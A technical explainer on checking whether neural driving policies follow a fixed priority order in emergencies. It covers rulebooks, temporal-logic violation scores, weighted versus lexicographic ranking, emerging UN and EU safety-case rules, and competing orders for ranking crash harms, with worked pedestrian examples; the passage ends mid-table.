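# Checking That a Learned Driving Policy Follows a Fixed Priority Order in Emergencies

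## The task: a neural driver, a priority order and the proof that is wanted

A learned driving policy is a neural network that turns what a car senses into a planned path or steering and braking commands. Engineers train it on recordings of human driving, in simulation, or both. It contains no readable rules, such as a line of code for a person standing in the road, so people learn how it behaves by watching it drive.

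Manufacturers and regulators may still want the car to follow a strict priority order in emergencies, in which, for example, avoiding people ranks above staying in its lane. Showing that a network follows such an order is much harder than stating it, and it is hardest when the car can no longer avoid every collision. Every manoeuvre then violates the usual no-collision requirement, so that requirement cannot distinguish the right manoeuvre from the wrong one.

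### Learned driving policies in 2025 and 2026

Engineers traditionally built self-driving software as a chain of modules that detect objects, predict where they will go and plan a path around them. The planner is often ordinary code that a person can read. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research up to June 2026 on the alternative, end-to-end systems. In these, training adjusts the whole system, from sensors to driving output, to improve the final plan. Most current end-to-end networks still keep a good deal of internal structure, such as a bird's-eye map of the scene or a list of nearby road users. Other learned planners handle only the planning step. PlanT, from 2022, starts from a list of objects and a route and outputs a plan.

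The form of a policy's output matters more for checking it than its internal design does. PilotNet (2016) mapped a camera image directly to a steering command. A steering command is hard to judge on its own, since the same command has different consequences at different speeds. A path, meaning a series of points that the car should pass through over the next few seconds, is easier to judge because an engineer can compare it with the road edge and a pedestrian's position before the car moves. Guan and colleagues note that paths have become the usual output. However, a separate controller has to follow the path, and a good or bad controller can hide what the network is doing.

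Many recent policies output a probability distribution over paths, because a network that outputs a single path can fail when human drivers choose different ones. If half of the drivers in the training data passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to output the one path closest to all of theirs may aim for the middle, where the obstacle is. VADv2 assigns probabilities to possible actions, and DiffusionDrive generates paths by diffusion, which refines random noise step by step into a path. A few systems build on language models. Waymo's EMMA, for example, writes its planned path as text.

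Whatever the policy outputs, it drives in a closed loop: its actions change what it senses next. If the car drifts slightly off line, the next camera image comes from a position that the human recordings seldom contain, so the next output may be somewhat worse, and the errors can build up until the car leaves the road. An open-loop test omits this feedback. It shows the network a recorded scene and measures how far the proposed path lies from the human driver's. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, falls between the two. It uses real sensor recordings and scores safety and progress, but other road users do not react to the car. An open-loop test is a poor guide to emergencies because it never moves the car, and what matters in an emergency is where the car ends up and how fast it is going.

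### Two senses of "only sampled"

People sometimes object that the behaviour of a learned policy is "only sampled". The phrase runs together two facts that need different treatment.

Observers have only a finite number of rollouts (a rollout is one recorded run of the policy, from a starting situation to an end), while the car could meet endless situations. This is true of every learned policy, even one that always gives the same path for the same input. More rollouts cover more situations, but never all of them.

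The other is that some policies choose at random. A policy that draws its path from a distribution may brake in one run and swerve in the next, with the same pedestrian at the same distance. If a policy draws a bad path once in a hundred runs of some scene, a tester who runs that scene once has a 99% chance of missing the problem and marking the scene as covered.

Engineers can remove this randomness, for example by fixing the random numbers or always taking the path that the network ranks highest. That helps only if the car on the road runs in the same way, and choosing by rank means that the ranking needs checking too. Guan and colleagues warn that generative planners can produce plausible but unsafe paths and that ranking the samples is hard. They recommend comparing the selected path with the best of several samples. This comparison shows whether the policy had a better path available,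 but safety depends on the selected path because the car follows that one. If the randomness stays, any claim about the policy has to say whether it covers every path the policy could draw or limits the probability of a bad one.

### Constraints, priorities and a pedestrian

All the calculations use one example. A car drives along a straight road, and a pedestrian stands still in its lane. A double solid line separates this lane from the next one, which is empty for now.

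| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 15 m/s (54 km/h) |
| Delay before braking or steering takes effect | 0.3 s |
| Grip, which limits how hard the car can brake | 8 m/s² |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 7 m/s² |
| Sideways movement needed to clear the pedestrian | 2 m, across the double solid line |
| Distance to the pedestrian | *d*, which varies |

The car can stop in its lane without violating any priority if *d* is large, but it can't avoid hitting the pedestrian if *d* is very small.

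A hard constraint, such as "Never cross a double solid line", forbids something outright, and a recording of the drive is enough to tell whether the car obeyed. A priority rule, such as "Cross the line rather than hit a person", specifies which of two bad outcomes to accept when the car cannot avoid both, and the recording alone is not enough to tell whether the car obeyed. If the car crossed the line with plenty of room to stop, it broke the traffic rule unnecessarily. If it made the same movement with no room to stop, it did the right thing. A checker therefore has to know what else the car could have done, which makes priority rules much harder to check than hard constraints.

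Constraints also stop being useful once *d* is so small that every manoeuvre ends in a collision. A conventional planner that treats "never hit a person" as a hard constraint then finds no solution. A neural network still outputs an action. It might brake with full force and strike the pedestrian at low speed, or hold its speed and strike them at 15 m/s, and the constraint counts both simply as failures. A priority order can rank the two, provided that its rules measure how bad a violation is. Researchers write such orders as rulebooks, which are sets of rules with a relation that ranks some above others. Some laws address the separate question of which harms belong at the top.

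### What would count as proof

Testing means running the policy in chosen situations and looking at what happens. Verification means proving that a stated property holds throughout a stated set of situations, including all those that nobody will ever run. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, set out the simplest version, which concerns a single decision. (Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, with rewards. The checks apply to other trained networks too.) Let *f* be the network, *X* a set of inputs and *Y* a set of unsafe outputs. The policy violates the property exactly when

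∃ *x* ∈ *X* such that *f*(*x*) ∈ *Y*,

that is, when at least one input in the set leads to an unsafe output. Such an input is a counterexample. In their illustration a robot has an obstacle directly ahead and can go forward, left or right. *X* contains every sensor reading within a fixed error of the true one, and the property demands that "forward" never come out on top. For the car, *X* might contain every sensor reading compatible with a pedestrian 30 m ahead, and *Y* every output that brakes too weakly.

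Over a whole drive, a counterexample is a sequence of states that ends in a violation. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes model checking as exploring all possible executions of a simplified model of the system. It either confirms that they all satisfy the specification or returns a counterexample. Falsification only searches for a counterexample. Finding one shows that the policy violates the specification, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

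A verification method is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Suppose that the car must brake at no less than 5 m/s² for every input in some set, and that the network's true outputs on that set run from 6 to 8. A sound method might compute the range 4 to 9, which contains all the true outputs. Because this range includes values below 5, the method cannot confirm the property even though it is true, so the method is incomplete. Bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through a network layer by layer, often fails to confirm true properties for this reason.

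Engineers can tighten the range by splitting the set of inputs into smaller pieces and treating each piece separately. Some methods become complete with enough splitting, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Marzari and colleagues note that the underlying problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time. This is a serious obstacle for a network that takes in several camera images at once.

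A sound proof is also only as useful as the property it proves. A proof about one decision does not cover the next two seconds, and Marzari and colleagues stress that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an unsafe state as small errors add up. All but one of the formal tools in their overview check single steps. The exception uses a certificate from control theory, a kind that depends on a model of how the system moves. If the model assumes the tyres grip at 8 m/s² but the road is wet, the proof does not apply to the real car. Testing is still no substitute for proof, since runs alone cannot exclude a rare failure. But calling a policy "verified" is incomplete without stating the property, the situations covered and the model of the world used.

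### Who has to be convinced

The manufacturer's own safety engineers are the first to need the proof. Who needs it next depends on the country. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both systems are moving towards requiring a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

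Two industry standards shape a manufacturer's safety case. ISO 21448 concerns harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor misreads a scene or a network plans badly. A manufacturer following it looks for hazardous scenarios and the conditions that trigger them, shows that the risk in the known scenarios is acceptable, and argues that few dangerous ones remain undiscovered. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers the claims in the safety case, the argument that connects them to evidence, and an independent assessment of the whole case. Neither standard requires a formal proof about the neural network.

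The United Nations rules are newer. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its framework for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The framework consists of a global technical regulation (No. 26) and a UN Regulation (No. 185) under which authorities grant approvals. Regulation No. 185 was still legally a draft in late 2026. Under a notification that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the countries bound by the underlying treaty have until the end of January 2027 to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do.

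Under these rules an automated system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must create no unreasonable risk. The scenarios it must handle include normal, critical and failure scenarios, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises the global text, says the manufacturer must run a safety management system, carry out virtual, track and real-road tests, write a safety case, and report on the vehicles after release. Under Regulation No. 185, assessors check whether the combined test results cover enough to support the safety case's claims, according to a paragraph of the regulation reproduced in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by Foretellix, which sells testing software.

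So much depends on which claims the manufacturer chooses to make. The careful human driver is an imprecise standard for emergencies, since careful drivers might well disagree about the pedestrian and the double line. Proposed guidance on the UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, treats that driver as a general point of comparison and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, without favoring any single approach. A manufacturer that wants credit for a priority order would probably have to write the order into the safety case and provide evidence for it.

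The European Union's rules, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 (consolidated version of 24 March 2026), take a similar approach. They keep performance tests but also require manufacturers to provide documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users, in the relevant scenarios and over its lifetime. In the United States, the road safety agency NHTSA is only now updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 and is taking comments until July 2027. The proposed chapters include one on the safety case.

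Regulators have barely begun to address end-to-end networks specifically. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN working group take them up, arguing that it is hard to see how they reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find the cause after an accident. Under the proposal, the group would first identify the issues and later develop specific requirements if it decides any are needed.

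Published research does not yet give these authorities much evidence they can use. Guan and colleagues surveyed public papers on end-to-end driving and found that most report measured improvements in safety but give no formal guarantees. They describe the evidence as "still dominated by benchmark performance rather than deployable safety certificates". They also note that companies may hold unpublished safety evidence, which the survey could not cover.

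Benchmark results are especially poorly suited to checking a priority order. nuPlan, for example, combines measures of safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules, and the total doesn't show whether the policy left its lane to protect a pedestrian or endangered the pedestrian to stay in its lane. WOD-E2E comes closest to a comparative judgement among the benchmarks in the survey, because it scores planned paths in rare scenes against the paths that human raters preferred. It is an open-loop test, so it can show that a policy proposed the better path, but not that the car would have got through the scene safely.

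## Writing the priority order as rules with scores

A computer can check a recorded drive against a priority order only if the order is precise. "Avoid collisions before keeping to the lane" is too loose. The checker needs a score for how badly the car broke each rule, and a way to compare two drives when the first did better on one rule and worse on another.

### From a sentence to a formula

Most rules of the road exist only in ordinary language, in traffic laws and driving manuals that differ between countries. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) surveys attempts to translate them into temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing what happens over time. The simplest of these languages deal only with the order of events. For example, one formula in the survey uses no speeds, distances or durations,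 and requires the car to slow down whenever a pedestrian is on the road, until the pedestrian reaches the pavement.

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds clock times and measured quantities. In STL, Mehdipour and colleagues write a speed limit as

G[0,*T*] (*v*(*t*) < *v*max),

where *v*(*t*) is the car's speed at time *t*, *v*max is the limit and *T* is the length of the drive. The operator G, for "globally", means that the condition in brackets holds at every moment from 0 to *T*. The operator F, for "eventually", means that it holds at one moment at least. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for driving systems, use F for reaching the destination:

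F[0,*T*] (*p*(*t*) ⊆ *R*),

where *p*(*t*) is the patch of road that the car covers and *R* is the target region. Engineers can combine such formulas with "and", "or", "not" and "until".

Every STL formula also has a robustness value, a number that is positive if the car complied and negative if it did not. For the speed limit, the margin at each moment is *v*max − *v*(*t*), and the robustness is the smallest margin over the drive. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and a recording contains speeds of 44, 47 and 52 km/h. The margins are 6, 3 and −2, so the robustness is −2. For F, the robustness is the largest value over time. The robustness of two formulas joined by "and" is the smaller of their values, and "not" flips the sign.

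*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) computes a violation score from the robustness. The score is zero when the robustness is zero or more. Otherwise it is the robustness without its minus sign, so the speeding car above scores 2.

This automatic score is sometimes too crude. Halder and colleagues give the example of a car that must leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. One path returns to the lane afterwards and another never does, but both cross the lane boundary by the same maximum distance, so the standard robustness gives them the same value. The researchers therefore designed a robustness value that combines how far the car strays with how long it stays there.

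Robustness is a poor measure of collisions for a similar reason. The gap between car and pedestrian is zero at the moment of impact, whether the car is travelling at 5 m/s or 15 m/s. Chang and colleagues use an STL formula to decide whether a collision happened and a separate formula, based on kinetic energy, to score it. The pedestrian example uses a simpler collision score, the square of the impact speed, which is proportional to kinetic energy for a given car. Its line score is 1 if the car crosses the double line and 0 if it does not.

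### The rulebook and the order it creates

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced rulebooks at the self-driving company nuTonomy, which used them to specify how its cars should behave. A rule is any function *r* that gives each possible outcome *x* a number *r*(*x*), which is zero for full compliance and larger for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene, so a complete rollout is an outcome. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority relation. For any two rules, one outranks the other, they rank equally, or the relation leaves them unranked. The relation must be a preorder, which means that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

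The ranking of rules then produces a ranking of outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if

for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a rule *r*′ that outranks *r* and has *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*).

*x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule on which *x* is worse, there is a more important rule on which *x* is better. If *x* is at least as good as *y* but not the reverse, *x* is strictly better. If neither is at least as good as the other, the rulebook does not compare them.

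This definition does not mark any outcome as forbidden. Censi and colleagues deliberately left this out because a car whose options are all terrible still has to take the least terrible one.

When the priority relation ranks every rule strictly above or below every other, the result is lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words. If *x* scores better than *y* on the most important rule on which their scores differ, *x* wins, because any rule on which *x* does worse must rank lower. The size of the differences on lower rules does not affect the result.

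### The pedestrian at 17 metres

Suppose the pedestrian stands 17 m ahead. The car travels 4.5 m during the 0.3-second delay, which leaves 12.5 m. If it then brakes at 8 m/s², the square of its speed on reaching the pedestrian is

15² − 2 × 8 × 12.5 = 25,

so it hits them at 5 m/s. Swerving does better. Moving 2 m sideways at 7 m/s² takes about 0.76 s, and in that time plus the delay the car covers about 15.8 m. It clears the pedestrian with just over a metre to spare. (This ignores the time that the car needs to build up sideways acceleration.)

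| Manoeuvre | Impact speed | Collision score | Line score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed in the lane | 15 m/s | 225 | 0 |
| Brake fully in the lane | 5 m/s | 25 | 0 |
| Swerve over the double line | No impact | 0 | 1 |

With the collision rule ranked above the line rule, swerving comes first, braking second and holding speed last. Swerving ranks above braking because it has a better collision score, even though its line score is worse. With the ranking reversed, braking would come first, and a car that followed its specification perfectly would hit the pedestrian at 5 m/s. Censi and colleagues use nearly the same scene, with an obstacle too close to stop for and a clear path across a double line. Under their rulebook, the car also crosses the line, provided that nobody outside the picture is in the way.

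### Why a weighted sum is different

Many planners instead multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Let the weight on collision be *A* and the weight on crossing be *B*. The total is 25*A* for braking and *B* for swerving, so a planner that minimizes the total picks the collision when *B* exceeds 25*A*.

Few engineers would knowingly value a painted line that highly, but they can do it by accident through their choice of units. Suppose someone scores the crossing in centimetres and the car goes 100 cm over the line. With equal weights, the penalty is now 100 for the swerve and still 25 for the collision.

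A larger weight on collision corrects the choice at 17 m, but not at every distance. The car needs about 18.56 m to stop. If the pedestrian is 18.55 m away, the car brakes fully but still hits them at about 0.45 m/s, which gives a score of 0.2. With equal weights and the original line score of 1, the sum again favours the collision. Increasing *A* shrinks the range of distances where this happens but never eliminates it, because the impact speed can be arbitrarily close to zero.

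Halder and colleagues note that when scores are continuous, usually no formula can turn a lexicographic order into a single number that ranks everything the same way. Weights that preserve the order do exist under special assumptions, such as when every score is yes-or-no.

A planner needs less than that, because it only has to find the same best path as the strict order in its current situation. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) works out when a weighted sum does this for convex problems, where any blend of two possible plans is also possible and scores no worse than the same blend of their scores. (Choosing which side to pass an obstacle on is not convex, because the path halfway between the two hits the obstacle.) If penalties grow in proportion to the violation, it is often possible to compute a range of weights that gives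 exactly the strict order's choice. Planners often square the violation instead, which makes the penalty for a very small violation almost zero. No finite weight is then large enough whenever obeying the rule fully would make the plan worse on other counts.

Hajieghrary and colleagues at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, also tested the common practice of spacing weights widely, such as 100 for safety, 10 for traffic law and 1 for comfort. They used recorded driving scenes from nuPlan to calculate suitable weights, and found them for 11 of 14 scene types. The weights were nearly equal for nine of the 11, at about 1:1:1 or 2:1:1, while the other two needed wider spacing than 100:10:1. No single set of weights matched the strict order at every sampled moment of an episode. In one episode sampled every 0.1 s, weights that worked at one moment usually failed at the next.

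These results come from simulation with a research prototype, and the calculated weights did not significantly beat the usual ones when the researchers compared whole drives by priority. The results still give a checker good reason not to accept a list of weights as evidence of a priority order. Planners use weighted sums because solving one optimisation problem is faster than solving one for each priority level. A checker that compares two finished rollouts avoids this problem because it only has to compare their scores in order of priority.

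### When strict priority is too strict

Lexicographic order also has a weakness, because differences too small to matter can decide which path it chooses. Halder and colleagues compare a path with scores of 3.005 and 100 to a path with scores of 3.006 and 2. The strict order chooses the first path because its score on the more important rule is 0.001 lower, even though it is far worse on the other rule.

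They fix this by sorting scores into bands. Going 0.5 km/h or 1 km/h over a speed limit might fall into the same band, and going 10 km/h over into a higher one. Full compliance has its own band, so even the lightest contact with a pedestrian counts as worse than none. Two collisions at nearly the same speed can fall into the same band, in which case the line rule breaks the tie.

Bands also make it possible to combine the scores into a single number. Halder and colleagues give each rule its own block of binary digits and put the most important rule's block first, so the lower rules together can never outweigh a higher one. In the example of the broken-down vehicle, the collision score runs from 0 to 1, the progress score from 0 to 6 and the lane score from 0 to 3. The best path has scores of 0, 1 and 1, which combine into 0·32 + 1·4 + 1 = 5. The path that collides has scores of 1, 4 and 0,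 which combine into 48.

However, if two paths fall into the same band on an important rule, a lower-priority rule can reverse the ranking their exact scores would have given. In this example, all collisions share one band, so a 5 m/s impact and a 15 m/s impact count as equal. That may be acceptable for a planner that is expected to avoid every collision, but a specification for emergencies needs several bands for collisions.

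### Leaving rules unranked and refining later

A rulebook does not have to settle every priority. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle and has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by obstacle | Leaves the lane | Too close to obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, the shortest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *d*, the longest | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule against blocked paths ranks highest and the rule favouring short paths ranks lowest. The lane rule and the clearance rule come between them and are not ranked against each other. The rulebook places *b*, *c* and *d* ahead of *a*, and *c* ahead of *d* because *c* is shorter. It does not rank *b* against *c* or *d*, so a manufacturer may choose either to squeeze past within the lane or to move out. Ranking the lane rule above the clearance rule gives the order *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, while the reverse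 gives *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*. In planning experiments for nuTonomy's research car, the planned path changed in this way when the team swapped the two rules.

Censi and colleagues allow three operations to fill such gaps. Priority refinement adds a ranking between two rules that had none. Aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights. Augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

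Censi and colleagues prove that each operation preserves every strict preference already in the rulebook. If the original ranked *x* strictly better than *y*, the new version does too. The operations can only break ties and rank pairs that the original left unranked. This would let a regulator fix a few top priorities while manufacturers fill in the rest without overturning them. Censi and colleagues recommend roughly this division because they think public debate should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability.

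The restriction on where a new rule may go is essential. Suppose an engineer adds a passenger comfort rule above the collision rule in the pedestrian example. Full braking and swerving are uncomfortable and holding speed isn't, so holding speed, which hits the pedestrian at 15 m/s, moves from last place to first in the ranking.

Refining a rulebook keeps its strict preferences and adds more, so a manoeuvre that was unbeaten under the original may be beaten under the detailed version. The manufacturer therefore has to check the car again after refining, even if it already has a proof for the original. A proof that the car always picked an unbeaten manoeuvre under the detailed rulebook also covers the original.

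Under the 2019 definition, equal rank alone does not permit any trade-off between rules. If *x* is better than an alternative on one of two equal rules and worse on the other, the rulebook does not compare *x* with that alternative. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), which extend rulebooks to uncertain outcomes, both describe a weighted sum as the case in which all rules have equal rank. But a weighted sum also requires someone to merge the rules and choose the weights, which introduces the trade-off, so a safety case should state those weights alongside the ranking.

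### Ranking classes of rules

Leaving the order of some rules open is useful in a shared standard but awkward for a planner that has to choose or a test that has to end in pass or fail. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) removes nearly all of these open comparisons with a structure called TORQ, short for "total order over equivalence classes". Every rule belongs to a class, rules within a class have equal rank, and each class ranks strictly above or below every other class.

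To compare two paths, a checker looks at the most important class of rules that either path violates. If only one path violates it, the other path wins. If both do, the checker takes each path's largest score within the class, and the path with the smaller one wins. If those scores are equal, the checker moves down to the next class. In one example, the top class is clearance from parked vehicles, the middle class is lane keeping and the speed limit, and the bottom class is comfort. Path *a* passes too close to a parked vehicle and loses to both other paths. Paths *b* and *c* both break rules in the middle class, where their largest scores are 0.1 and 0.4, so *b* wins.

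Comparing the largest scores makes sense only if a 0.4 for leaving the lane is about as bad as a 0.4 for speeding. Xiao and colleagues put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and the choice of scale implicitly weights the rules within the class.

Taking the largest score also discards information. Suppose one path scores 0.4 on lane keeping and 0.1 on speeding, and another scores 0.4 and 0.3. The first is better on these rules, but the largest scores are equal, so if the checker compares comfort next, the second path can rank higher. Under the 2019 rulebook definition, it would rank lower. Where the difference matters, most obviously for collisions with people, giving each rule its own class avoids the problem.

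### Nineteen rules in seven groups

A realistic rulebook is much larger than the pedestrian example. In 2019, Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. ScenicRules is a useful public example of medium size, for which Chang and colleagues collected 19 objectives from earlier research and wrote a formula or scoring function for each.

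| Rules | What the car should do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not hit pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users | Kinetic energy the car loses plus energy the person gains |
| 2 | Not hit vehicles | Kinetic energy both vehicles lose |
| 3 | Stay within the drivable area | Area of the car outside it plus squared distance from it, at the worst moment |
| 4 | Stay on the correct side of the road | Area of the car on the wrong side, summed over time |
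| 5, 7 | Keep enough time before a possible collision with a person (5) or vehicle (7) | For people, the largest shortfall below a threshold |
| 6 | Slow down when approaching a vulnerable road user | Largest shortfall in braking |
| 8–12 | Keep clear of people on and off the road, and of vehicles ahead, left and right | Largest shortfall in distance |
| 13 | Obey the speed limit | Square of the greatest excess |
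| 14, 15 | Stay in the lane (14) and near its centre (15) | Number of time steps not fully in the lane; summed distance from the centre |
| 16 | Reach the target region | How far the car still was from being fully inside, at its closest |
| 17–19 | Drive comfortably | Summed jerk, forward or backward acceleration, and sideways acceleration |

The score for Rule 3 includes the area of the car outside the drivable area. That area stops growing once the whole car has left, so on area alone a car 1 m off the road would score the same as a car 20 m off. Chang and colleagues added the squared distance to tell them apart.

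Ranking 19 rules by hand is impractical. Chang and colleagues put the number of possible orders at more than 10^35, including those that leave some pairs unranked. Even if every rule had to rank strictly above or below every other, there would be about 10^17 orders.

They propose a hierarchical rulebook, which sorts the rules into seven groups: safety-critical, road compliance, safety-enhancing, precautionary, social interpretability (being predictable to others), progress and passenger comfort. Every rule in a higher-ranked group outranks every rule in a lower-ranked one. Within a group, the order follows a simple principle, such as giving all rules equal rank or putting vulnerable road users first. Seven groups can be strictly ranked in only 5,040 ways, and a person can give a reason for each step in the ranking.

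Engineers can then adapt the rulebook by moving whole groups. Progress might rank above road compliance for an ambulance on duty, so that it can drive against traffic. The precautionary and safety-enhancing groups could move up for a car with weak brakes. Chang and colleagues offer their ranking only as a starting point and compare it with human preferences, which provides separate evidence of whether it is good. However the rules are grouped, engineers still have to decide whether the top ones should count harm or fault.

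ScenicRules' documentation page, *Rulebooks*, describes a rulebook as a text file that lists the rules, the sets of rules with equal rank, and the pairs in which the first rule outranks the second. The pedestrian example would need only one line in the list of pairs. Comparing two rollouts returns one of four results: larger, smaller, equal or "noncomparable". Anyone writing a pass-or-fail test has to decide in advance whether "noncomparable" counts as a pass or a fail.

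### Scores that spoil a correct ranking

A specification can rank its rules properly and still recommend the wrong manoeuvre because a score is badly designed. For example, a yes-or-no score cannot rank two violations of the same rule. Suppose the collision score at 17 m is 1 for any impact and 0 for none. Swerving still ranks first, but holding speed and full braking now tie on both collision and line keeping. A comfort rule at the bottom of the rulebook would break the tie in favour of holding speed, so the specification would rank hitting the pedestrian at 15 m/s above hitting them at 5 m/s. This error has no effect while the swerve is available, but it determines the car's behaviour when every manoeuvre ends in a collision.

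The ScenicRules error value adds up a weight for each rule the car broke, and a rule's weight doubles with each additional rule ranked below it. This value is useful for finding bad rollouts, but it doesn't measure how badly the car broke each rule, so comparisons between collisions should use the full violation scores.

Censi and colleagues similarly warn that if a 45 km/h speed limit is given a yes-or-no score, a car that has exceeded the limit once gains nothing by slowing down again. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest amount by which the car exceeded it.

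A graded score also depends on how shortfalls are combined across time steps. Suppose a car should keep 1 m from other vehicles. One path passes a van at 0.4 m for one time step, a single shortfall of 0.6 m. Another passes a row of parked cars at 0.7 m for five time steps, giving five shortfalls of 0.3 m. If the score is the largest shortfall, the second path is better, with 0.3 against 0.6. If the score is the sum, the first is better, with 0.6 against 1.5. The maximum penalizes only the closest pass, while the sum also penalizes staying too close for longer. Because the sum doubles if the simulator records time steps twice as often, both rollouts must use the same recording rate.

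Chang and colleagues measured how much such choices matter on a public dataset of paths through 92 scenarios. Switching vehicle clearance from maximum to sum changed the preferred path in only six comparisons. Requiring only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road changed the preferred path in 69, although the priority ranking stayed the same. In the pedestrian example, a swerve that puts half the car over the line could then count as full compliance instead of a violation. The exact scoring formulas therefore belong in the safety case along with the ranking, and the manufacturer should fix both before testing starts.

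## Choosing which harm comes first

A rulebook ranks whatever rules its authors put into it, so somebody still has to decide which collision counts as the least bad.

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, argued in *Ethical Decision Making during Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014) that designers cannot avoid choosing which harm to prevent first. Automated cars will sometimes crash even when every part works. In the last second a passenger has no time to take over, so software controls the car until the impact. It can compare several ways of crashing, which may hurt different people. Designers still make a choice if they leave the question out of the specification. For example, a car that always brakes in its lane will hit whoever is in front of it if it can't stop in time. In a learned driving policy, training determines the choice, and perhaps nobody ever wrote it down.

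### Three orders that disagree

A variation on the pedestrian example shows how much the possible priority orders differ. The pedestrian again stands 17 m ahead, so full braking leads to an impact at 5 m/s, but the neighbouring lane is no longer empty. In one version, the swerve ends in a head-on crash with an oncoming car that is also travelling at 15 m/s. In the other, the car scrapes an empty parked van, which changes the velocity of the car's occupant by 1 m/s. Both cars weigh 1,500 kg and carry one person, and everybody weighs 75 kg.

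The most obvious order puts minimizing total harm first. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring harm to people by the kinetic energy a collision transfers to their bodies. In a simple version, each person's score is ½ × mass × (change in velocity)², and the total harm is the sum of these scores.

| Outcome | Change in velocity | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and hit the pedestrian | 4.8 m/s for the pedestrian, 0.2 m/s for the person in the car | About 850 J |
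| Swerve into the oncoming car | 15 m/s for each driver | About 16,900 J |
| Swerve and scrape the van | 1 m/s for the person in the car | About 38 J |

By this score, the car should brake if the other lane contains the oncoming car and swerve if it contains the van. The order counts everyone, doesn't require deciding who is to blame, and still gives guidance when all the options are bad. But energy is only a rough measure of injury. A pedestrian hit by a car and thrown forward at 10 m/s gets the same score as a belted driver whose car abruptly slows by 10 m/s, although the pedestrian is likely to be hurt much more badly.

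A fault-first order ranks collisions by who caused them. Censi and colleagues illustrate it by adding an oncoming vehicle to their double-line scene. The car can either hit the obstacle in its own lane (path *a*) or cross the line and hit the oncoming vehicle (path *b*). Their rulebook ranks the rule that scores collisions for which the car is at fault above the rule that scores collisions caused by a third party, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. They also ran their planner on a scene with an unavoidable collision, and it planned a different path when the at-fault rule ranked above the third-party rule than when the two ranked equally.

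The best argument for fault first is that traffic depends on people trusting each other to follow the rules. The oncoming driver did nothing wrong and had no part in the emergency. If automated cars may steer into her lane whenever their calculations favour it, she can no longer rely on driving properly to keep her safe. Abuse is also a worry. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) discusses the possibility that pedestrians may step out in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop.

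Few people would accept the consequences of applying this order strictly, though. It ranks every collision that is the car's fault as worse than every collision that isn't, regardless of severity. A car following it would hit a pedestrian who had no right to be in the lane, even if it could scrape an empty van instead. Fault is also hard to establish in a fraction of a second. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that one pedestrian may run into the road out of carelessness and another because someone is chasing them, and a car can't be expected to tell the difference.

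A third order protects pedestrians and cyclists before vehicles and their occupants. Pedestrians and cyclists have no bodywork around them and pose little danger to others. Geisslinger and colleagues observe that without motor vehicles there would be hardly any traffic deaths. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) uses a rulebook that ranks the rule against hitting vulnerable road users above the rule against hitting vehicles.

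A strict version of this order also goes wrong in the example. Under the top rule, swerving into the oncoming car is the best option because it avoids hitting the pedestrian, even though it causes a head-on crash at a closing speed of 30 m/s and the pedestrian would have been hit at 5 m/s.

| Order | Oncoming car in the other lane | Empty van in the other lane |
|---|---|---|
| Least total energy | Brake | Swerve |
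| Fault first | Brake | Brake |
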